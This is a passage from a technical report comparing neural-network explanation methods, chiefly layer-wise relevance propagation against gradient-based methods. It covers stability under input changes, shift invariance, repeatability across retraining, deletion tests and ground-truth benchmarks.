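Some of this difference arises because squared sensitivities don't have to add up to the output. But that can't fully explain it, because simple Taylor decomposition also jumped, and its scores do add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases. Montavon and colleagues plot the result for one digit and one network and give no stability score, so we can't tell from this how large the advantage usually is.

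### Searching for the worst nearby input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned stability into a number for each input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, within a small neighbourhood:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

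This is the earlier measure of explanation continuity, restricted to the surroundings of one input and with ordinary distance in the numerator. In their experiments, "near" means that no feature changes by more than 0.1. It is impossible to try every such x′, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new candidate based on the results so far. The search stopped after 200 evaluations, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate.

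They applied this to 100 MNIST test digits and a convolutional network, and compared gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP-epsilon with three methods that alter the input and observe the output. One of these, LIME, fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. The results appear as box plots without exact values. Small changes to the input significantly affected the explanations from every method, including LRP-epsilon, and affected LIME's most.

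This result doesn't count against z-plus. With a small ε, LRP-epsilon is almost the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the two should be about equally stable. The comparison between methods is also rough, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not put the scores on a common scale.

They also searched for the worst case for one photograph and a larger network, a ResNet. The original and altered images looked nearly identical, and the network classified both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were very different.

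Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a related score called max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|R(x') - R(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity can be estimated by drawing random points within the radius r of the input and keeping the largest change in the explanation. Where a ReLU network's gradient jumps, the local Lipschitz ratio can be infinite, but max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the explanation scores do.

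The choice of r can reverse a comparison. For the maximum network, the input (2.01, 1.99) is about 0.014 from the boundary where the two inputs are equal. With r = 0.03, the neighbourhood crosses the boundary, and max-sensitivity is 1.41 for the gradient, 2.85 for gradient times input and 0.034 for z-plus. With r = 0.01, the neighbourhood stays on one side, and the values are 0, 0.01 and 0.011, so the gradient looks the most stable and z-plus the least.

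Yeh and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for the gradient on MNIST, which SmoothGrad lowered to 0.23. On ImageNet photographs, they multiplied the gradient by the image's difference from a baseline, and SmoothGrad reduced the score from 1.16 to 0.59. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same procedure left it at 1.15. They did not test LRP, so these numbers show only how unstable the gradient is and how much averaging can help.

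A constant explanation gets the best possible max-sensitivity, so Yeh and colleagues also measure infidelity, the average squared error when the explanation is used to predict how the output changes under larger alterations of the input. They prove that if an explanation varies much more than the function around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby, so this kind of instability is a fault in the explanation.

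SmoothGrad also reduced infidelity in most of their tests, for example from 4.12 to 1.84 for the gradient on MNIST. Moderate smoothing can therefore improve both scores, although Sarpong and Commey point out that there is still a trade-off between describing the function at the exact input and describing its average behaviour over the neighbourhood.

### Noise and colour changes on larger networks

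Binder and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison on larger networks. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three trained classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. They altered each image either with random noise of variance 1 or with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Contrast, for instance, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value.

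The stability test used two separate sets of altered copies of each image. It averaged the heatmaps within each set, scaled each average to length 1, and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance is smaller when the heatmaps vary less from copy to copy.

Each entry in the table is the median distance for a gradient method divided by the median distance for an LRP rule, with 25 copies in each set. A value of 2 means the LRP averages were twice as close together. The β columns refer to LRP-alpha-beta, where β = 0 corresponds to z-plus.

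| Network and change | Squared gradient ÷ LRP, β = 0 | Squared gradient ÷ LRP, β = 1 | Squared gradient ÷ LRP-gamma, γ = 1,000 | Gradient times input ÷ LRP, β = 0 | Gradient times input ÷ LRP, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, noise | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| EfficientNet, colour | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ResNet, noise | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| ResNet, colour | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
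| Swin, noise | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Swin, colour | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With β = 0, LRP is more stable than both gradient methods on every network. Its advantage over the squared gradient grows to between 3 and 5 with 100 copies. With β = 1, which reintroduces negative relevance, much of the advantage disappears, and on ResNet-50 LRP is about as stable as the squared gradient.

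LRP-gamma matches z-plus on the convolutional networks but does poorly on the transformer, where its averages are more than twice as far apart as those of the squared gradient and it also does worse than gradient times input. Binder and colleagues did not check whether γ met their condition for keeping the denominator away from zero. They found signs of outlying images with very large distances at γ = 100, which suggests that this value is often too small. Yet γ = 1,000 did well in deletion tests on the same transformer, so the setting that does well on faithfulness is not the stable one.

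Without the scaling to length 1, the ratios for the squared gradient against LRP-alpha-beta are between 69 and about 78,000. These ratios are a poor measure of the heatmaps' stability, because the LRP scores in this experiment add up to 1 by construction, whereas the gradient can have any size. Multiplying a heatmap by a constant doesn't change what a viewer sees.

Even the scaled comparison with gradient times input somewhat favours β = 0, because β = 0 gives non-negative heatmaps. Two such heatmaps of length 1 can be at most 1.41 apart, while heatmaps with both signs can be 2 apart. The comparison with squared gradients doesn't have this problem, since they are also non-negative. Both comparisons concern averages over many copies, as used in SmoothGrad, and the ratio for two single heatmaps could be different.

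### Shifting every input by the same amount

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change that has no effect on the network's computation. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate:

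$$b_{\text{new}} = b - \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here m is the shift, in this case −1 for every pixel. The activations in the first layer and every layer above it stay the same. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tested whether explanations stay the same when a constant shift is added to every input and the network's bias is adjusted to cancel it. Gradient maps stayed the same, because the shift doesn't change any slope. Gradient times input changed, and so did LRP in the form tested, which takes zero as its root point. Integrated gradients stayed the same with a black image as the baseline but changed with a baseline of zero.

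A neuron with two input pixels illustrates the reason. The neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). If x₁ is white and x₂ is black, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 2. The shift changes the input to (0, −1) and the bias to 3, so the output is still 2.

| Method | Original pixels | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared sensitivity | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
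| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| LRP pixel rule, range shifted with the data | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Under LRP-0 the white pixel loses all its relevance, the black pixel gets −1, and the remaining 3 goes to the bias. Zero represents black in the original images and white in the shifted ones, so the two explanations use different baselines. But a heatmap doesn't show its baseline, and developers often shift pixel values for reasons unrelated to explanation.

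The last row of the table shows that the result applies to only some forms of LRP. LRP fails this test when the rule in the first layer measures contributions from zero. The pixel rule from deep Taylor decomposition measures each pixel from the ends of its permitted range, so it gives the same explanation if the range moves with the data. The squared-weight rule is also unaffected because it doesn't use the input values. The rules used in higher layers make no difference, since the activations and weights there haven't changed.

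When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkered pattern instead of a uniform value, integrated gradients changed with both baselines, including the black one, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black image. PatternAttribution gave the same heatmaps under both shifts. It is a version of deep Taylor decomposition that derives its root points from how the inputs and each neuron's output vary together in the data, and adding the same shift to every input doesn't affect how the inputs vary. Adding SmoothGrad to a method didn't change whether it passed, since SmoothGrad only averages that method's explanations.

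Sensitivity analysis does better than LRP-0 on this test. It passes because it needs no reference point, but for the same reason it can't measure how much a feature contributed.

### Retraining the network

Training usually starts from random weights, so training twice on the same data produces two different networks, even when they are equally accurate. If a doctor reads a heatmap as information about a disease rather than about one particular network, the heatmap needs to stay similar when the network is retrained.

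In 2019, Eitel and Ritter compared the repeatability of heatmaps from LRP and other methods. They trained a convolutional network ten times to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, each time from new random weights, and compared the average heatmaps of the ten runs. The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) reports that LRP had the most repeatable heatmaps overall and the best agreement on the ten most relevant brain regions. Gradient times input and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that drops negative signals during the backward pass, also did far better than occlusion, which covers parts of the scan and records the effect. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes LRP and guided backpropagation as the most consistent methods, but adds that the ten runs differed significantly under every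 method.

This is a good result for LRP, but the heatmaps were averages over many patients, and the heatmap of a single patient may vary more. Agreement between runs also doesn't by itself show that a method explains the networks well, since a method that hardly used the trained weights would give similar heatmaps for all ten networks. Disagreement can be correct if the networks rely on different parts of the brain.

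*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that plain gradients differed greatly between retrained models. On a German credit data set, two models' lists of the most important features shared just over one feature on average. On a Taiwanese credit data set, two models' explanations of the same person were usually only two to three times as similar as one model's explanations of two random people.

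More recent work finds that broad patterns change less with retraining than details do. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied gradient attribution to neural networks that plan vehicle routes, using four separately trained copies of each. Two copies agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important broad family of features in 95% to 99% of cases for one type of network, but only about 63% for some others. The paper attributes the disagreement over single stops to near ties, where a small change in the scores reverses the order.

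*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) likewise notes that heatmaps vary with the random seed, but finds that correlations between the scores of whole image regions stay stable across training runs of two image classifiers. Neither study tested LRP, but their results suggest adding up relevance over regions before comparing networks, which a decomposition allows.

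Researchers who use heatmaps rarely check their stability. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) reviewed 75 studies and found that 62 had not evaluated robustness.

### Deliberate changes

Dombrowski and colleagues deliberately changed even z-plus heatmaps while keeping the network's output almost the same, so the robustness found for z-plus applies to accidental changes, such as noise or different lighting. Tests on randomly perturbed copies of an image measure how much a heatmap typically varies, but someone who wants a misleading heatmap can search for an unusual case, and low average variation doesn't limit how much the heatmap can change in that case. An auditor who receives images from a party with an interest in the outcome therefore can't treat a plausible LRP heatmap as proof that the network used the right evidence.

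## Deletion experiments

A stable heatmap can still mark the wrong features, as the even split does. To check whether the marked features matter, researchers delete them and see whether the network's output falls quickly, as it should if the prediction depended on them. Much of the early numerical evidence that LRP explains predictions better than sensitivity analysis came from this procedure, known as pixel-flipping.

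### How pixel-flipping works

The experimenter computes a heatmap for the original input and sorts the features from highest to lowest score. They replace the first feature with a placeholder, such as zero, and record the output. They then replace the second feature as well, and continue down the list without recomputing the heatmap.

The recorded outputs form a curve. Maess and colleagues describe the usual score, the area under this curve, where a smaller area means a better explanation. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where a larger value is better:

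$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k deletions and L is the total number of deletions. The final score is the average over all the images in the test.

For example, in the model f = 2a − b + 4c from the start of the report, deleting a feature means setting it to zero. At a = 3, b = 1, c = 0, the contributions of a, b and c are 6, −1 and 0, which rank the features a, c, b from largest to smallest. Their squared sensitivities are 4, 1 and 16, which rank them c, a, b.

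| Ranking | Order of deletion | Score at the start and after each deletion | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | a, c, b | 5, −1, −1, 0 | 4.25 |
| Squared sensitivity | c, a, b | 5, 5, −1, 0 | 2.75 |

In the first row, the drops from the starting score are 0, 6, 6 and 5, which average 4.25. Sensitivity analysis does worse because it ranks c first, and c was already zero.

The result of a deletion test depends only on the order in which the features are removed. In the maximum network at (3, 1), squared sensitivity, LRP-0 and z-plus all rank x₁ first, so they all produce the outputs 3, 1, 0 and an AOPC of 1.67. The test therefore can't show whether x₂ should have a relevance of 0, as under LRP-0, or 0.5, as under z-plus.

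*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing a method's score with the scores of two other deletion orders, one random and one from a brute-force search for the best-scoring order. The second comparison shows how much the method could improve.

### Handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping in the same paper as LRP. They used a network with three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLU neurons, which classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. Pixel values ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying its value by −1.

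When Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, the score for the correct digit fell sharply. It fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. The score also fell fast when they flipped only background pixels with high relevance, which turned a three into an eight. The blank area to the left of a three is evidence that the digit isn't an eight, so they decided against using the digit's outline as a standard for good heatmaps.

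One experiment tested negative relevance by explaining the wrong class. For 1,011 images of the digit three, relevance was computed for the class "eight", and the pixels with the most negative relevance were flipped first. At some intermediate shares of flipped pixels, the network classified the threes as eights. On 983 images of fours, the same procedure raised the score for "nine" only moderately, because the flips turned the fours into a noisy blob on top of a stick.

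These results show that the LRP scores carried information about what the network responds to, but not that LRP has an advantage over gradients, since Bach and colleagues compared it only with near-zero scores and random order. They also used the basic rule without a stabiliser, which in a ReLU network is the same as gradient times input except in how it treats biases. They acknowledge that digits slightly favour their method, because networks learn such shapes well and people can easily judge the result.

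### Photographs

Samek and colleagues ran the first large comparison of layer-wise relevance propagation with sensitivity analysis. They used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, a collection of object images, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, two collections of scenes. One existing convolutional network classified the object images, and another classified both sets of scenes.

They deleted squares of 9 × 9 pixels instead of single pixels, and filled them with uniformly random values. Each square covered 0.157% of the image, and they deleted 100 per image, or 15.7% of its area. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the influence of chance. They filled the squares randomly because they reasoned that a region should count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways reduces the score.

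The experiments compared LRP-alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) and LRP-epsilon (ε = 0.01 and ε = 100) with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, which sends a signal from the output back through the network's weights and drops negative values at each ReLU. On all three datasets, LRP had the largest AOPC, followed by deconvolution and then sensitivity analysis. The paper presents the scores only as curves, so we can't give the exact differences.

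On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than deleting squares at random. On MIT Places, with the same network, it beat random deletion, at least at first. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the network having been trained on MIT Places, and they argue that its partial derivatives are unreliable on images from elsewhere. If so, the same problem could affect the deletion test, because a photograph with random squares is also unlike the training images.

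Samek and colleagues also used the heatmaps' file sizes to compare how noisy they were, because noisy images compress badly. The average PNG file was 154 or 155 kilobytes for LRP, 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for sensitivity analysis. This confirms that the LRP heatmaps were less noisy, but a heatmap with little noise can still highlight the wrong part of an image.

The experiment did not include gradient times input, so we can't tell how much of LRP's advantage came from its propagation rules. LRP-epsilon, which is close to gradient times input when ε is small, did slightly better than LRP-alpha-beta, so gradient times input might well have scored close to LRP.

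A deletion score also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues measured the AOPC of heatmaps for a network at different stages of training on CIFAR-10 and found that it rose with the network's accuracy. Scores for two explanation methods are therefore comparable only if both explain the same network.

### Documents

In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) adapted the test to text. They trained a convolutional network to sort posts from internet discussion groups into 20 topics, and it reached 80.19% accuracy. The network represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and they deleted a word by setting all 300 to zero. For LRP, they scored a word by summing the relevances of its 300 numbers, and for sensitivity analysis, by summing their squared slopes.

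Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, extended this to three networks, whose filters cover one, two or three consecutive words. They deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 documents and measured how often the network still found the right topic. There were three experiments:

| Documents | Topic explained | Words deleted first | Effect on accuracy with LRP | Effect with squared sensitivity |
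|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | True topic | Highest score | Steepest fall | Smaller fall |
| Classified wrongly | True topic | Lowest score | Largest rise | Smaller than with random deletion |
| Classified wrongly | Predicted topic | Highest score | Largest rise | Smaller than with LRP |

LRP had the largest effect in every experiment and for every network. The second experiment gave the clearest result, but sensitivity analysis had little chance of succeeding in it, because squared slopes are never negative and the lowest-scoring words are therefore those with almost no influence. LRP can give the lowest scores to words that are evidence against the true topic, and deleting these helps the network.

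*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a post from the same collection, about sickness in space, that the network classified as medical. Both methods picked out words such as "sickness" and "discomfort", but only LRP gave negative scores to "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which point to the topic of space.

For the network with two-word filters, the two methods ranked the same word as most relevant in 81.9% of a sample of 1,165 documents. They agreed on the top two words in 42.6% of the documents and on the top four in 4.0%.

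### Later comparisons

These early experiments mainly compared LRP with squared gradients. Later studies used stronger alternatives, and their results are less one-sided. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared LRP with integrated gradients and occlusion on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It filled the deleted pixels by inpainting, which estimates them from their surroundings and so avoids obvious artefacts.

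Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall, but its curve then levelled off. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, images in which small changes mislead a network, and reports that LRP and occlusion did not encounter them. A score that covered only the first few deletions would have ranked integrated gradients first. The fast fall is a success only if the deleted pixels carried evidence for the class, rather than merely exposing a weakness of the network.

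Arras, Montavon and colleagues reported in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) that LRP gave better results than a gradient-based method on recurrent networks such as LSTMs. This extended the earlier finding to another kind of network, though the study came from the same research group. Researchers have since also run deletion tests on transformers.

### Inputs unlike the training data

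A network's output can fall after a deletion because evidence has been removed, or because the altered input is so strange that the network no longer works properly. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes this ambiguity as one of the most serious flaws of pixel-flipping. It notes that deleting isolated pixels lowers a network's performance by more than the loss of their information would.

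The pattern of deleted pixels could distort a comparison between methods. A gradient map tends to scatter its high scores over the image, while a z-plus map tends to concentrate them, so deleting the highest-scoring pixels damages the image differently in each case. Random deletion, the usual baseline, also scatters the damage. Deleting larger squares, as Samek and colleagues did, leaves fewer isolated pixels but introduces conspicuous edges.

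Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They delete the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network is trained on images with deletions, its accuracy should not fall merely because the deletions are unfamiliar. In their tests, many popular gradient-based methods ranked pixels no better than chance, while two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did better. These results weaken the case for plain gradients but don't support LRP, which the study did not test.

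Retraining also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, and a good heatmap marks the water. If we delete the water and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise hulls instead and may be just as accurate. The heatmap would get a poor score even though it was right about the original network. Retraining shows whether the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining pixels lack, but an auditor wants to know what the existing network used.

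The retrained network can learn from the deletions themselves. If the heatmaps for boats always mark a boat-shaped area, the outline of the deleted area reveals the class. Rong and colleagues found in 2022 that this leakage strongly affects the results. Their alternative, Remove and Debias, fills the deleted pixels in a way that makes the outline harder to detect. It doesn't require retraining, so the test uses the original network, but the filled-in images still only approximate natural ones.

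### The choice of replacement

No way of deleting a pixel is neutral. Experimenters can make it black, give it a random or average value, or estimate it from its neighbours. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff showed in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024) that this choice can produce contradictory rankings of explanation methods.

The linear model shows how this happens. Suppose the average values in the data are a = 3, b = 1 and c = −1, and we replace each deleted feature with its average. Deleting a now has no effect, because its value is already average. With the order a, c, b, the scores are 5, 5, 1, 1 and the AOPC is 2. With the order c, a, b, they are 5, 1, 1, 1 and the AOPC is 3. Sensitivity analysis now has the higher AOPC, although the model and the heatmaps are the same as before.

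The ranking reverses because the contributions 6, −1 and 0 are measured from a baseline of zero, while this test uses the averages as its baseline. Measured from the averages, the contributions are 0, 0 and 4, and c would correctly rank first. A fair test of a decomposition should therefore use the same baseline as the decomposition, and anyone who uses a different one should at least say so.

Blücher and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by the difference between the areas under two curves, one from deleting the highest-ranked features first and one from deleting the lowest-ranked first. They report that this score makes rankings of explanation methods consistent across many replacement schemes, but the ranking can still depend on the replacement value. In the linear model, the score is higher for contributions when the replacement is zero (3.5 against 0.5) and higher for sensitivity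 when it is the average (2 against 0).

Some changes to the deletion test affect the size of a method's advantage without changing which method does better. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compared RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the output, with a modified version of RISE. On ResNet-50, the modified version had an ordinary deletion score about 14% lower, where lower is better (0.354 against 0.411). On a version of the test designed to reduce the effect of unusual inputs, its score was 25% lower (0.192 against 0.256).

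More recent results show larger shifts. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compared attribution methods by how well they predict the effect of altering each part of an image. The ImageNet test deleted one patch at a time. The other test altered parts in two other ways, using FunnyBirds, a set of bird images with separate parts. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
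|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, an estimate of the Shapley value | 0.299 | 0.447 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |

KernelSHAP leads clearly on ImageNet, where it computes its scores from the same patch deletions that the test uses, but loses this lead on FunnyBirds. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients swap ranks. The two tests differ in their images as well as their alterations, so we can't attribute the whole shift to the type of alteration. Still, a method can do well in a deletion test because its own procedure resembles the test.

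### Large changes and small ones

LRP also resembles the deletion test. In a linear model, a feature's contribution equals the effect of setting it to zero and half the effect of multiplying it by −1, so ranking features by contribution gives the best possible order for both tests. In a nonlinear network, gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero, whereas the squared gradient doesn't account for how much the feature's value would change.

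Each method does better when the test measures what that method was designed to measure, so a different alteration can favour sensitivity analysis. If we reduce each feature of the linear model by 1 instead of deleting it, the order a, c, b produces scores of 5, 3, −1 and 0, with an AOPC of 3.25. The order c, a, b produces 5, 1, −1 and 0, with an AOPC of 3.75.

Samek and colleagues argue that their test doesn't artificially favour LRP, because it doesn't use conservation. That is true, but LRP's advantage here would come from how it accounts for what is in the input. They also accept that sensitivity analysis targets a slightly different problem. A gradient describes a coordinated change to the whole image in one direction, while their test is meant to identify regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction. Arras and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between the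 two methods' results on text to their objectives.

Despite its bias, the test is useful to an auditor who wants to know which parts of an image a classifier relied on. Such an auditor is interested in large changes, so LRP's advantage over squared gradients is relevant. For a given network and replacement scheme, a good deletion score supports the claim that removing the top-ranked features together lowers the output quickly. It doesn't show that the relevance values have the right size, or that gradients describe small changes badly, which would have to be tested by making small changes.

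### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A deletion curve passes through many partly deleted images, and the area under it combines the network's responses to all of them. The main proposal in *DECAF* is a method for separating different kinds of response to these images. The method takes two versions of an input that differ in one respect, such as the background of a photograph. It reveals both step by step, starting from the same blurred image, and records the difference between the network's two scores at each step.

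The final difference, between the fully revealed versions, is the reference. Differences with the same sign as the reference count as evidence, and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all the differences count as fragility. For example, if the differences at three steps are 1, −2 and 3, their average size is 2, which splits into 4/3 of evidence and 2/3 of contradiction. If they are 1, −2 and 0, the average size of 1 is all fragility.

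You applied this to 72 image classifiers and photographs with exchanged backgrounds. One procedure sharpened the whole image gradually, and the other revealed it region by region, much like pixel-flipping in reverse. The region-by-region procedure increased both the total response and contradiction by about 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but hardly changed evidence.

The choice of procedure also affected comparisons between classifiers. You's rankings of the classifiers by total response were only weakly correlated between the two procedures, at 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change. The rankings by evidence were much more similar, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77.

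In another test, You compared cases with nearly equal total responses. In 96.4% of the comparisons, the largest of the three components matched the behaviour that You had measured separately. The total alone reached 35.0%, but it is a weak baseline because a single number gives no basis for choosing among three kinds of behaviour.

These results suggest that the area of a deletion curve may partly measure reactions to half-deleted images that have little to do with the complete image. You's main comparisons don't include LRP, so we can't use them to determine how much of LRP's advantage in the early experiments came from such reactions. The method also doesn't identify the cause of fragility, which could be an unnatural input or a prediction close to the boundary between two classes.

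## Tests where the right answer is known

A deletion test damages the input, and nobody knows beforehand which features should rank first. Researchers can avoid both problems by generating data from a rule they choose, so that they know which features matter. They then train a network on the data and compare the explanations of its predictions with the rule.

An explanation is supposed to describe the network, which may not have learned the rule used to generate the data. Suppose that the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and that the two inputs are almost equal throughout the data. A network that computes 2x₁ is then nearly as accurate as one that adds the inputs. A correct explanation of this network assigns no relevance to x₂, but the test would count that as an error. A good test therefore needs evidence beyond high accuracy that the network solved the task in the intended way.

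### Questions about objects in a picture

The CLEVR data set consists of computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* provides 10,000 such pictures, with masks that mark the pixels of the objects relevant to each question. For 39,761 simple questions, the mask marks a single target object. Each picture shows 3 to 10 objects, so a good heatmap has to pick out the target among them.

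The network combines a convolutional part for the picture with an LSTM for the question, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Two measures compare its heatmaps with the masks. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{mask}} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The table shows means for simple questions that were answered correctly. The second-to-last column gives mass accuracy for large targets only, and the last column gives it for a mask that contains every object in the picture.

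| Method | Mass | Rank | Mass, large targets | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with the pixel rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LRP, z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

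LRP had the best scores for the target object, and the comparison with gradient times input shows that its rules matter. LRP-epsilon in every layer did very poorly, which fits its close relation to gradient times input. Composites had no advantage over z-plus here, unlike in the tests with boxes around objects. Integrated gradients put almost all of the attribution on objects, but less of it on the target object. For large targets, the plain gradient's scores were much closer to LRP's.

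Integrated gradients achieved 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. The uninformative grey background differs from a black baseline, so it can receive a contribution. According to the paper, gradient times input would probably also have done better with pixel values centred on zero, because the background would then have been close to zero.

These scores are optimistic for all the methods because the experimenters tried several variants of each and reported the one that scored best on the benchmark. Nobody can choose a variant this way without masks. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Wojciech Samek, one of the experimenters, also co-wrote the original LRP paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

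The measures need one non-negative score per pixel, so the experimenters also tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels. For mass accuracy, adding the squares of the channel scores generally worked best. Squaring exaggerates differences. If the target scores 3 and the rest of the picture scores 1, the target's share of the total is 75% before squaring and 90% after. A mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that LRP assigned 85% of the output to the target.

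To check that the network used the target, the paper repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The scores barely changed: 0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for integrated gradients, 0.49 for the gradient and 0.42 for gradient times input. This is good evidence that the target is the right standard, though an imperfect one. The masks leave out shadows, which could reveal an object's shape. The network also has to distinguish the target from the other objects, so relevance on those isn't necessarily a mistake.

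### Adding and subtracting numbers

The masks show where relevance should be, but not what size or sign it should have. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested both with arithmetic in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. Their LSTMs read a sequence of positions with two slots each. Two positions have a number in the first slot, and all the others have one in the second. The network has to add the two first-slot numbers or subtract the later one from the earlier one. For subtraction, the relevance of the earlier number should rise as that number increases, and the relevance of the later number should fall as that number increases.

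They trained 50 networks for each task. Each network had a single memory cell and a mean squared error below 0.0001, even on sequences longer than those in training. Networks this small and accurate are unlikely to have solved the task in an unexpected way. The table gives the correlations between each number and its relevance, and the share of absolute relevance on the two correct positions. The LRP variants in the table differ in how they treat a gate and the signal it multiplies.

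| Method | Addition: correlations | Share | Subtraction: correlations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |

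LRP passes this test only with the right rule for gates, and gradient times input does equally well. LRP had a larger effect than gradient times input in the same paper's word-deletion test on film reviews. Arras and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, which had done worse than LRP in an earlier comparison. They suspect that occlusion failed at subtraction because the networks had not been trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing.

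The table omits the squared gradient because it performed poorly. It does poorly on addition because the output is the sum of all the first slots, so its slope is 1 along each of them, even though most contain zero. A network that adds perfectly therefore has the same squared sensitivity at every position. In a sequence of 13, the two correct positions would together receive 2/13 of the total, or about 15%, and their scores would not change with the numbers. As with the absent feature in the linear model, these sensitivities are accurate but don't show which numbers the network added.

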